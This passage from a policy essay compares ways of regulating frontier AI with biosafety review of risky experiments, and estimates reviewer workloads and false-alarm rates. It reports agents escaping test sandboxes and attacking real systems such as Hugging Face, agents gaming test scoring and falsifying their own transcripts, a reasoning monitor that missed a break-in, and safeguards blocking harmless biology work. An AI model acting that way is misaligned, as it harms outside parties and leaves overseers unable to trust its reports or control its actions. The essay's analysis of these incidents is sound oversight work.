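| Amodei's proposals | Proposed November 2026 | Yes, including over training |

The US government has already stopped a model without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, it switched both models off for every customer. Anthropic, which lost sales as a result, says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern. The company understood the concern to be a jailbreak used to find a few minor software flaws, which it says other public models could find without a jailbreak. The pharmacy chain, the hospital and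 the virology laboratory would all have lost access that evening if they had been using Fable 5, without anyone reviewing what they used it for.

### Does the harm come from the model or the setting?

People who would rather review uses usually point out that the same output can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a malicious link. The text may look like any other business message, and the model that writes it has no information about what is behind the link. A model that refused to write any email that could be used this way would be of little use in an office.

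Testing before release has the same difficulty. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that regulators would have to anticipate every harmful task, every tool and every setting, including tools not yet invented. It proposes continuously evaluating systems in real use instead. The triage results also support evaluation in real use, since the models did much better on completed records than in live conversations.

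Some existing laws already apply to AI based on how it is used. Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine but still governs how AI tools handle patients' data. Perault compares AI to a hammer, because the law punishes a person who hits someone with a hammer but does not regulate how hammers are made.

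This is persuasive for the pharmacy and the hospital, but much weaker for a model that could guide a science graduate through making a known weapon. Punishing misuse afterwards is tolerable for hammers because a hammer kills few people and the threat of prison deters most people who might attack someone with one. Someone willing to start a pandemic may not be deterred, and a conviction would come too late. The setting still matters in biology, since a vaccine laboratory may need the same knowledge, so somebody should control who gets the ability. That is hard to do if the developer has already given it to everyone.

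Jérémie Harris, a co-founder of the security company Gladstone AI, objected to regulating AI by its uses when speaking to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca). Harris argued that some extreme risks are inherent in the model itself, and that nobody can count all the uses of a system such as ChatGPT, so regulators who addressed them one at a time could not keep up.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a danger that reviewing uses is poorly suited to catch. A model might learn during training to deceive people, and later blackmail or defraud its own user. Rules on use would put the duties on the user, even though the user would be the victim.

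### Are the thresholds too crude?

The best evidence against compute thresholds came in September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering it. It did significantly better than other frontier models, particularly in mathematics and coding. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Models of this type do better on many tasks when they have longer to think, and a count of training operations does not measure that improvement.

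As computing gets cheaper, a compute threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will cover ordinary ones within a few years. SB 1047's drafters tried to prevent this by adding a second condition, that the compute had cost at least $100 million. A regulator could also keep updating the threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this would be enough, because training compute becomes a worse guide to ability as developers rely more on other methods to improve models.

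Capability thresholds avoid that problem but create another. If a law imposes new duties on any developer that finds a dangerous ability, developers will have a reason not to look. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because the public still depends on those companies for much of what it knows about frontier models. Life-science investigators have the same incentive to avoid calling an experiment dangerous, and biologists never found a good way to remove it.

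These are serious faults, but how much they matter depends on what happens to a model above the threshold. If the model only has to be tested, then when it is harmless its developer loses some time and money. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is the worse error, and the remedy is to set the threshold low and use the tests to identify the dangerous models. The objection is much stronger against a law that would ban or license every model over a certain size.

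Reviewing uses also requires a rule for what triggers review. HB 1709, the Texas bill, might have required an impact assessment for a job advertisement because it applied to AI that could have a "material impact" on a person's access to jobs or services, or on the terms of those jobs or services. The biological policies replaced a list that missed new viruses with a definition that nobody could apply consistently. There is no reason to expect a list of risky AI uses to be easier to write, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier models to make possible kinds of activity that legislators cannot foresee.

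### Who bears the cost of a false alarm?

A safeguard on the whole model also affects people whose work isn't dangerous. When Fable 5 came out in June, its safeguards sent queries on certain topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average can hide large differences between users, since a biologist might trigger the safeguards every day while the pharmacy chain might never notice them.

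*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic had therefore judged that most of what the biology safeguards had blocked since June did not need blocking. The virology laboratory would have gained little, because its whole field remained off limits without special access.

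Wide margins are still in use. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards a temporarily wider margin while it worked on reducing false alarms. A reviewer who knew the laboratory, its staff and its viruses could set a much narrower margin than a classifier that sees one request at a time. This seems to me the strongest argument for reviewing uses instead of gating models.

But reviewing uses also burdens harmless users, and it spreads the burden among many more people. HB 1709 would have required risk-management plans and impact assessments from companies that merely used AI, and some of them might have given up on AI to avoid the paperwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the rest to hand decisions about AI to senior management. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who has found that general-purpose technologies tend to spread best when people throughout an economy can experiment with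 them. A badly tuned gate on a model can at least be fixed quickly. Anthropic changed one set of safeguards in August and every Fable 5 user benefited, whereas if a thousand hospital committees were too cautious, each would have to change its mind separately.

### Copies and the people who never apply

A gate works only as long as somebody controls the model. If a developer publishes the weights or a thief takes them, nobody can recall the copies. Knowledge of how to build such models also spreads. Some critics therefore want to focus on what people do with models rather than on the models themselves.

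I find this the least convincing of the four arguments, because a person who runs a copied model at home to plan a crime will not apply for a use review either. The police may catch that person under either system. If weights cannot be recalled, the decision before their release matters more, because it is the last one that can make a difference. The argument is right that a gate only delays the risk, because other developers will eventually reach the same level of ability.

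Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for regulating at the level of the model in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They worried that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in the most capable models, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that abilities spread quickly. They called for safety standards, for developers to register and report to regulators, and for enforcement, possibly including licences. Dangerous abilities can appear and spread before any deployer has chosen a use, when a committee that reviews uses would have nothing to review.

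Reviewing models also means examining far fewer things than reviewing uses. Between 9 June and 9 November 2026, Anthropic launched at least five frontier models, or about one a month, counting each Fable and Mythos pair as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. If all of them kept up that pace, a reviewer would see between 60 and 120 models a year. NIH alone supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens on its dual-use list. A government office with enough skilled staff could manage 120 models. At ten business days each, the time METR had for Opus 5.5, testing them would take 1,200 business days, so several teams would have to work at once.

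### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to any company that spends more than a set amount on frontier AI research (for example, $1 billion a year), regardless of which models it builds or how they are used. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, which their proposal would cover.) Small companies would be exempt, and officials would find it easier to follow the accounts of a few large firms than to keep up with changes in how those firms train models.

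They think an AI developer resembles a bank more than a drug maker, because it keeps running and changing its models after release. Regulators can reasonably approve drugs one at a time, since a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But they supervise a bank as a whole, because its products can become risky overnight if something goes wrong elsewhere in the bank. Similarly, a dangerous model inside an AI company could affect later models if the company used it to write their code or check their safety.

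A law that requires a report on each new model has to define "new model", which is awkward because developers constantly adjust, combine and extend the models they have. A company-based law avoids this problem. A developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in the models it was training, storing or running. It would report sooner if it was about to do something that might greatly increase a model's abilities or the risk of severe harm, whether or not the result counted as a new model. The duties could range from disclosure alone to something like the constant inspection of nuclear power stations. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between these options, partly because they may disagree with each other.

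Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split itself into pieces that each spend less than the limit. But courts and regulators already know how to treat linked companies as one, and with so few frontier developers an attempt would be easy to spot. The second, more troubling objection is that if dangerous abilities become cheap, a small company or a lone group well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon while spending far less than $1 billion. They admit that they have no very good answer to this. Strict limits on possessing or using powerful models might then be necessary, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan put more faith in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

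Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticisms of the other two approaches are stronger than their case that company-based rules could replace them. Spending is a sensible way to decide which firms a regulator should watch, but it doesn't establish whether Mythos 5.2 is safe to release or whether a hospital's triage tool works on its patients. Someone still has to test the model and decide whether to release it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that both other approaches would keep some role, and they regard a mixed law, in which one large model brings the whole company under supervision, as a sensible intermediate step. The FRONTIER Act already goes some way in that direction. It uses a compute threshold to identify frontier models and imposes duties that grow with the developer's size.

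## How does deploying an AI system differ from running a laboratory experiment?

Suppose the committee that reviews the virologist's ferret experiment must also review an AI model that the same laboratory wants to use to plan its work. The people and the viruses are the same in both cases, but the committee would know much less about what it was approving when it reviewed the model. It could, however, control the model in ways that nobody can control a virus.

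| Feature | Laboratory experiment | AI deployment | Easier to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the work | A written protocol with limits | A general purpose and open-ended requests | Experiment |
| Applicant | A named investigator with a career and a grant to lose | Customers who may be anonymous or lie | Experiment |
| Inputs | Viruses, animals, and DNA from suppliers | Software that people can copy | Experiment |
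| Rate of change | Fairly stable for a grant period | Models, prompts and tools can change weekly | Experiment |
| Records | Notebooks and yearly reports | Automatic logs of requests | AI |
| Stopping the work | Slow, and samples may remain | A matter of minutes | AI |
| Testing | Slow and costly to repeat | Cheap to repeat many times | AI |
| Enforcing conditions | Depends mostly on staff | Software can block some violations | AI |

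Most of AI's advantages depend on a provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. They disappear when customers run their own copies.

### Open-ended requests

A virologist's protocol names the virus, mutations, animals and containment. If it lists ten mutations and the laboratory tests an eleventh, an inspector can tell that the work has changed. An application to use a model for "planning experiments" gives the inspector nothing so definite to check. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that a language model produces outputs for many settings rather than serving one purpose.

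How much this matters depends on the product. The pharmacy chain's tool translates leaflets, and its software can reject any other request, so its description is about as definite as a protocol. A general assistant that answers any question is much harder to describe. A reviewer can ask for a narrower tool, but a virology laboratory limited to approved questions would lose much of what it wanted the model for.

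Biology is at a disadvantage in one respect, because even with a precise protocol, reviewers can't know an experiment's result in advance, and nobody can examine a mutated virus before making it. An AI model's answer exists before the customer sees it, so software can check it and hold it back.

### Customers with less to lose

A virologist has an employer, a publication record and a grant to lose. Penalties such as a ban on federal funding work because a scientist can't easily start again under another name. Someone who signs up to use an AI model may give false details, and may open another account or go to a competitor if the provider closes the first one.

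This is a serious weakness in any system that relies on customers to describe their own plans, but it affects some customers more than others. A hospital can't hide who it is, and a provider that offers trusted access can ask the virology laboratory for much of the information that a funder would want. The drawback is that an honest researcher without a well-known employer may struggle to get access.

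### DNA orders as a checkpoint

Companies that make DNA to order have had to deal with unknown customers for more than two decades. In 2002, scientists in New York showed that they could build infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how some companies responded by comparing orders with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins. When an order matched, a person looked into the customer before the company filled it.

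The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, worked with partners to compare synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points at which someone could interrupt a biological attack, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets. Its report *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) concludes that none of the others was as promising. Unlike an order for pipettes, which reveals almost nothing about the buyer's plans, a DNA order shows what the customer wants to make. Gene-length DNA also has only about 200 suppliers worldwide, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States.

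The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent test sequences to the developers of several screening tools without revealing which were dangerous. Every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous ones, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*. But *Beyond sequence similarity* warns that such tools can miss a hazardous sequence that doesn't resemble any on the list, and that AI can help design such sequences. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a trial version of a watermark that Google DeepMind has developed for proteins designed with AI. The watermark could help a supplier recognise such a design, but only if the designer used software that adds it.

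A more basic problem is that many suppliers screen badly or not at all. IFP staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to their shared office without being asked any questions. IFP's modelling suggests that raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% would achieve very little, because an attacker could still find one that doesn't. The benefits grow quickly once the share passes 50 to 60%, and IFP's target is 80%. These figures depend on assumptions about how attackers behave, and there is little evidence to test them because nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA.

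Cost is one reason for the gap. In 2009 two large suppliers proposed replacing human checks with automatic comparison against a prepared list, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. They withdrew the plan after criticism. AI may now make checks cheaper. A study that IFP cites put the cost of checking a customer at $1.18 with AI assistance and $14.04 with a human reviewer, with no loss of accuracy.

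The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended in December 2006 that the government tie its funding to the use of suppliers that screen. The White House issued a policy with verification and penalties on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements, which take full effect in October 2027:

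- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that NIST has verified.
- They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

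Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone, so the policy has the same gap as the dual-use rules. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt worries that someone could use shorter pieces to get around the 50-nucleotide minimum. Gigi Gronvall notes that many benchtop machines are already in laboratories, and the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back. She also points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it. NIST has a lot to do in a short time, and funding for the work isn't guaranteed.

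The policy may also help attackers learn which suppliers screen. IFP opposes publishing a list of those suppliers because it wants attackers to be unsure. But grant holders have to know which suppliers are certified, and an attacker could probably find out too. A law covering every supplier would mostly solve this problem within the United States, though *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many suppliers elsewhere have no duty to screen.

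Even with these gaps, the checkpoint gives biology an advantage over AI. It works whether an attacker got the design from a textbook, a colleague or a model, and whether or not a committee reviewed the project. Someone who uses a model to commit fraud or write malicious software doesn't need anything comparable from a supplier. The nearest equivalent to the checkpoint is the provider's computers, which an attacker with a copy of the model can avoid.

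### Approvals that go out of date

A grant proposal describes several years of work, and a yearly check can follow that work reasonably well. Experiments do drift from their proposals, as the EcoHealth grant showed, but a supplier doesn't alter a virus after delivering it to the lab. An AI deployment can change whenever the provider replaces the model, or when the deployer connects a new tool or rewrites the prompt (the standing instructions that shape the model's answers).

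A new version of an AI system can behave very differently from the last. In an alignment assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic describes a simulated hacking exercise that tempted models to attack systems outside the task. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Mythos 5.1, released less than three months later, did so about 30% of the time. A committee that had judged Mythos 5 in June would have had outdated evidence by September. Mythos 5.1 improved on this exercise, but a later version could behave worse.

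A committee could require the hospital to keep using the approved version of its triage model until a new one had passed the same tests. Most updates would then need a routine check instead of a fresh review. But the old tests may not cover an updated model's new abilities, so someone would have to notice when a change was large enough to need more thought.

### What a provider can control

A provider can keep a record of what its models do and search it later. When Anthropic learned in 2026 that its models had broken into outside computer systems during tests, it eventually searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. A university could not re-examine a year of its virologists' work nearly as thoroughly.

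Such searches can still fail. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of records that contained one of the four incidents. A customer can also split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, so no single record reveals it.

Providers can also withdraw access quickly. Anthropic switched off two models for every customer on the day it received the US government's directive in June 2026. Providers can act against particular users too. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how Anthropic found and disrupted the misuse of Claude for spying. By contrast, a virologist ordered to stop may still have samples in a freezer. Withdrawing access can't undo harm already done, however, and customers keep every answer the model has given them.

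Tests of an AI system are easier to repeat than laboratory experiments. A hospital could run a thousand simulated patients through its triage model overnight and do it again after each update, while every repeat of the ferret experiment takes more animals and more time. Investigators can also return a model to a point partway through an incident, change the evidence in front of it and see what it does, which biosafety officers can't do with a laboratory accident. Anthropic did this with break-ins by its models. Claude Opus 4.7 became significantly less likely to continue an attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

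In the hacking exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

Software can also enforce some conditions directly. An IBC can require a virologist to wear a respirator, but the virologist still has to put it on, whereas a provider can stop a model from connecting to laboratory equipment or block whole categories of request. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the break-ins it had studied most closely. A different monitor, which looks for dangerous behaviour in a model's written reasoning, would have missed the break-in by Mythos 5 because the model kept writing that the target was part of a simulation. Conditions that software can check from a model's actions are therefore safer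 than conditions that depend on the model's own account.

### Information as well as materials

DURC reviews are a closer match for AI than biosafety reviews because they concern knowledge as well as materials, and a model that answers questions has no organism to contain. When the advisory board debated the H5N1 papers, it was deciding who should learn which mutations mattered. A model provider faces much the same decision when the virology laboratory asks the model about those mutations.

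A provider can use trusted access to answer a vaccine researcher and refuse a stranger, an option the board lacked in practice. But the board had two manuscripts to review, while a model can produce new dangerous information in response to a question no reviewer anticipated.

The comparison with biosafety becomes more useful when models act as agents, carrying out tasks on their own with software tools. In 2026, several agents got out of the computer systems meant to contain them. Nobody had deployed them for a customer, so a committee that reviewed deployments would have had no application to consider.

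### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and the internet, but about 1,200 of them began communicating through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Some tasks were impossible, and many of the agents had been trying to find a way to pass anyway. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part regardless.

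The agents gained access to credentials and some private data at Hugging Face, and later to some of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that customer data was not affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the larger intrusion into Hugging Face began and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was.

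A review held only at release would also have come too late. The model mainly responsible was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it, so it might never have been reviewed. OpenAI also runs tests like this one to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so the damage happened while the company was gathering the evidence that such a review relies on.

METR's findings also show the limits of keeping records. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some false entries, all minor. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI reviewing more than a thousand very long transcripts, and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. They could still reconstruct most of what happened, which would have been far harder without records.

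The four incidents at Anthropic were smaller, and each involved agents working alone. All took place during the company's pre-release cybersecurity exercises. Irregular, an outside firm that Anthropic named in July, had built the exercises. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. An internal research model stopped when it identified its surroundings as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January, but it only became known in August.

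Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did. Both explanations matter to a reviewer. Proper isolation would have prevented the harm, and an IBC-style inspection could have found the open connection, but the models' behaviour surprised even the people who had tested them most.

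The testers had removed the models' cybersecurity safeguards to find out what the models could do without them. Outside testers have the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on real systems. Having a government body run the tests would make the release decision more independent, but it would not make the testing safe.

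The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones. Biology is ahead of AI on incident reporting, at least in its formal rules, because universities must already report significant laboratory accidents to NIH.

### Models that developers use themselves

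Developers do more with unreleased models than test them. According to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, they increasingly use their most capable ones to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. If an internal model writes flawed code for its successor, no customer is involved until the successor is released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as upstream of release because it shapes which products will exist and when.

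The same paper identifies two problems that biosafety officers would recognise. A company may be able to call its everyday use of a model "research" and so avoid rules written for deployments, and regulators can't ask about a system they don't know exists. Some disclosure is coming, because California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all involve periodic reports from developers. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge.

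The life-science pattern would improve here on a review that happens only at release. A university reviews the ferret experiment before it starts, whether or not the virologist publishes. A developer's committee could likewise treat "testing without safeguards" or "writing code for the next model" as uses that need approval, with conditions on isolation and monitoring. There are few frontier developers, so the number of cases should be manageable. The drawback, as at universities, is that the organisation would be reviewing its own work.

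### Weights that anyone can run

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it without an account. There are no central logs, nobody can cut off a user, and users can change the model or remove its safeguards. A thief who copies a private model's weights can do the same. OpenAI isolated the weights of the model behind the July break-in and tightened access to its other weights, but it expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

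In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Policy Approaches* considered three responses to open weights: restricting their release, monitoring models and acting when risks appear, or accepting and even promoting openness. Restriction would make it harder for attackers to adapt the most dangerous models, but it would hinder independent safety research and achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. A limit based on model size would miss some serious harms, because people already make sexual images of children with open models well below the size the government was considering.

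One option was staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step while watching for harm. The developer could use logs and account closures while they still work, and publish the weights only if nothing serious had emerged. It would learn about ordinary misuse during this period, but less about an attacker who was waiting for the weights.

Use-specific review would still work for deployers who are willing to follow the rules. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers is as easy to find as one that buys access, and a committee can examine its triage tool in the same way. But this review would not stop an attacker who runs the model in private. If that attacker wants to make a virus, the best remaining chance to stop them may be when they order synthetic DNA, so the gaps in screening those orders matter more as open models improve.

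## Could review committees keep up with the number of AI deployments?

Even if every deployer were willing to apply for review, reviewers would still need time to read the applications. University committees keep up partly because a dangerous experiment takes months or years and few laboratories can do one, whereas a business can connect a model to a new task in an afternoon. Jérémie Harris raised this objection before the Canadian committee, arguing that regulators who reviewed uses one at a time would fall behind. The strength of the objection depends on a few numbers that nobody has measured well, so any calculation has to start from assumptions.

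### How many deployments are there?

AI companies tend to count customers, developers or agents, and none of these is quite a deployment. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an analysis of the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic had 11,900 customers that each brought in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 at the end of September 2025. *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in July that its models reached more than two million businesses. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that over 8.5 million developers build with the company's models each month.

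The largest figure comes from Agent 365, where Microsoft's customers register their AI agents. Office 365 IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) reports 40 million registered agents in July, and AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* reports more than 50 million a quarter later.

Some of these figures overstate the number of deployments. Ten developers may work on one product, and Office 365 IT Pros asks how many of the registered agents do any useful work. Other figures are too low, since one hospital can have several deployments. BNN Bloomberg reports that many businesses are moving to cheaper models, including open ones from China, and a business that runs such a model on its own computers may not be counted at all. One million deployments is a convenient round estimate and probably a cautious one.

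### Reviewer time

Suppose, for illustration, that each review takes ten hours. Five committee members would reach that total if each spent two hours on the case. Suppose also that a full-time reviewer works 1,600 hours a year. The number of reviewers needed is then

1,000,000 × 10 ÷ 1,600 = 6,250.

The figure of ten hours per case is a guess. The 90-day target for outside review of risky biology can't be used to estimate it, because that target limits how long an applicant waits, not how many hours reviewers work. At two hours per case, 1,250 reviewers would be needed, and at 40 hours, 25,000.

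If only some deployments triggered review, the work would fall in proportion. The table keeps the ten hours and counts each item as one deployment, which overstates the number of deployments for some figures and understates it for others.

| What is counted | Number | Reviewers for all | Reviewers for 1% | Reviewers for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's customers above $100,000 a year | 11,900 | 74 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
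| Illustrative round number | 1 million | 6,250 | 62.5 | 6.25 |
| Businesses that OpenAI's models reach | 2 million | 12,500 | 125 | 12.5 |
| Developers building with Google's models | 8.5 million | 53,125 | 531 | 53 |
| Agents in Microsoft's registry | 50 million | 312,500 | 3,125 | 312.5 |

Reviewing models involves far fewer cases than reviewing uses. At 120 frontier models a year, the high end for American developers, spending ten eight-hour days on each would take 9,600 hours, or six full-time jobs. Assigning a team of five to each model would raise that to 30. So reviewing one in a thousand of a million deployments would take about as much staff time as a modest programme of model testing. The number of deployments is an overwhelming objection to reviewing all of them, but a fairly weak one to reviewing only those selected by a trigger.

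Money is not the main obstacle either. If each reviewer cost $200,000 a year, 6,250 of them would cost $1.25 billion, or $1,250 per deployment. Tully reports that Anthropic alone took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A customer that spends $100,000 a year on a model could afford a $1,250 fee, but a shop that spends a few hundred dollars would probably stop using it.

Skilled reviewers are harder to find than money. Many people could learn to check a model used to translate leaflets, but few can judge what a virology laboratory might do with one. Local committees would help with cases like the translator, because two million businesses could each find ten hours for review more easily than one office could find 20 million hours. But the committees would also disagree with one another. To address a similar problem, the U.S. Government policy on risky biology lets the White House science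 office and other agencies re-examine a subset of studies to see whether funders apply the rules consistently.

The workload would grow as deployments changed models and as use increased. If each deployment changed its model four times a year and each change took two hours to check, a million deployments would need 11,250 reviewers. AlphaSense reports that Microsoft's registry grew by more than 30% in one quarter, a rate that would nearly triple it in a year. A review office would have to hire and train people at the same pace to keep up.

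### When almost every flag is wrong

Review also produces mistakes, and when danger is rare most of the flags will be mistakes. Suppose one deployment in 10,000 is dangerous, so that a million contain 100 dangerous ones. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of these and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones. They would then make

- 100 × 0.80 = 80 correct flags, and
- 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms.

Only 80 of 10,079 flags are right, or 0.8%, and 20 dangerous deployments go ahead. In general, if p is the dangerous share, d the share of dangerous cases caught and f the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged, the proportion of flags that are right is

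pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f).

Because dangerous deployments are so rare, the rate of wrongful flags (f) matters much more than the detection rate (d). If reviewers caught all 100 dangerous deployments instead of 80, the proportion of flags that were right would still be 1%. If they still caught 80 but wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless deployments instead of 1%, it would rise to 7.4%. For half the flags to be right, they could wrongly flag only about one harmless deployment in 12,500. Even the editors at Nature's publisher flagged about one biology paper in 2,600, nearly five times that rate, and nobody knows how many dangerous papers they missed.

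A false alarm need not lead to a refusal if a second group reviews the flagged cases. If that group spent another ten hours on each case, with the same error rates, it would confirm 64 of the 80 dangerous deployments and clear all but about 100 of the harmless ones. Nearly 40% of the remaining flags would then be correct, and the second review would require only 63 more reviewers. However, it would miss 16 dangerous deployments, in addition to the 20 missed in the first review. The gain also depends on the second group making different mistakes from the first. If both groups flag a harmless vaccine laboratory because they see the word "virus", the second review won't correct the error.

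The delay burdens the harmless deployers. If 9,999 of them each waited 90 days for a second opinion, they would lose about 2,500 years in total.

A good trigger helps more than either of these corrections, because it raises the share of dangerous deployments among those sent to reviewers. The figures for how many dangerous deployments each trigger includes are again assumptions.

| Trigger selects | Dangerous deployments included, of 100 | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
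|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 90 | 72 | 99 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 40 | About 10 | 81% |

The option in the middle row is attractive because it needs 1% of the staff and misses only eight of the 80 dangerous deployments that would otherwise be caught. But this works only if someone can write a rule that exempts 99% of deployments and only a tenth of the dangerous ones. If the rule were no better than chance, the 1% under review would include only one dangerous deployment.

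Selecting deployments for review by subject matter and connected tools would work better than selecting them by volume of use. Committees could, for instance, review deployments that involve detailed questions about pathogens or control of laboratory equipment. This rule would help less with uses that are hard to describe in advance. A volume threshold would be easy to apply. Google had over 375 cloud customers that each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year, and about two reviewers could handle one case from each. But those customers could easily include a pharmacy chain that translates leaflets all day, and the threshold would miss a virology laboratory that asks a few hundred careful questions.

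### Declarations and audits

Biologists dealt with volume largely through self-identification, and the same arrangement would let most AI deployers through without a review. The share of dangerous deployments caught would be

qs + (1 − q)as.

Here q is the share of dangerous deployments that their deployers declare, s is the chance that reviewers recognise the danger when they look, and a is the share of undeclared deployments that auditors examine. The first term covers declared deployments, and the second covers undeclared ones that auditors examine.

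If q = 0.2 and s = 0.8, again for illustration, review without audits catches 16% of the dangerous deployments. Adding audits at a = 0.25, the maximum rate in the U.S. Government policy, doubles that to 32%, still leaving about two-thirds undetected.

Raising any one of the three numbers by ten percentage points has a similar effect. A higher audit rate brings the share caught to 38.4%, a higher declared share brings it to 38%, and better detection brings it to 36%. The maximum effects differ more. Perfect detection would catch only 40%, because reviewers would still miss the cases they never see, whereas full declaration would catch 80%. Auditing everyone would also catch 80%, but it would amount to universal review.

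The audits also take a lot of reviewer time. If nearly all of the million deployers declared nothing, auditing a quarter of them at ten hours each would take about 1,560 reviewers. If 80 of the undeclared deployments were dangerous, those reviewers would audit 20 of them and recognise 16, while also raising about 2,500 false alarms.

The declared share therefore matters most, and audits are useful mainly because they can raise it. If the fear of an audit raised q from 0.2 to 0.5, the share caught would rise from 32% to 50% with no extra auditing. That fear might influence a hospital but would have little effect on an anonymous customer. An audit of declarations also can't reach someone who never files one. If half of the undeclared dangerous deployers filed nothing, the share caught would fall from 32% to 24%.

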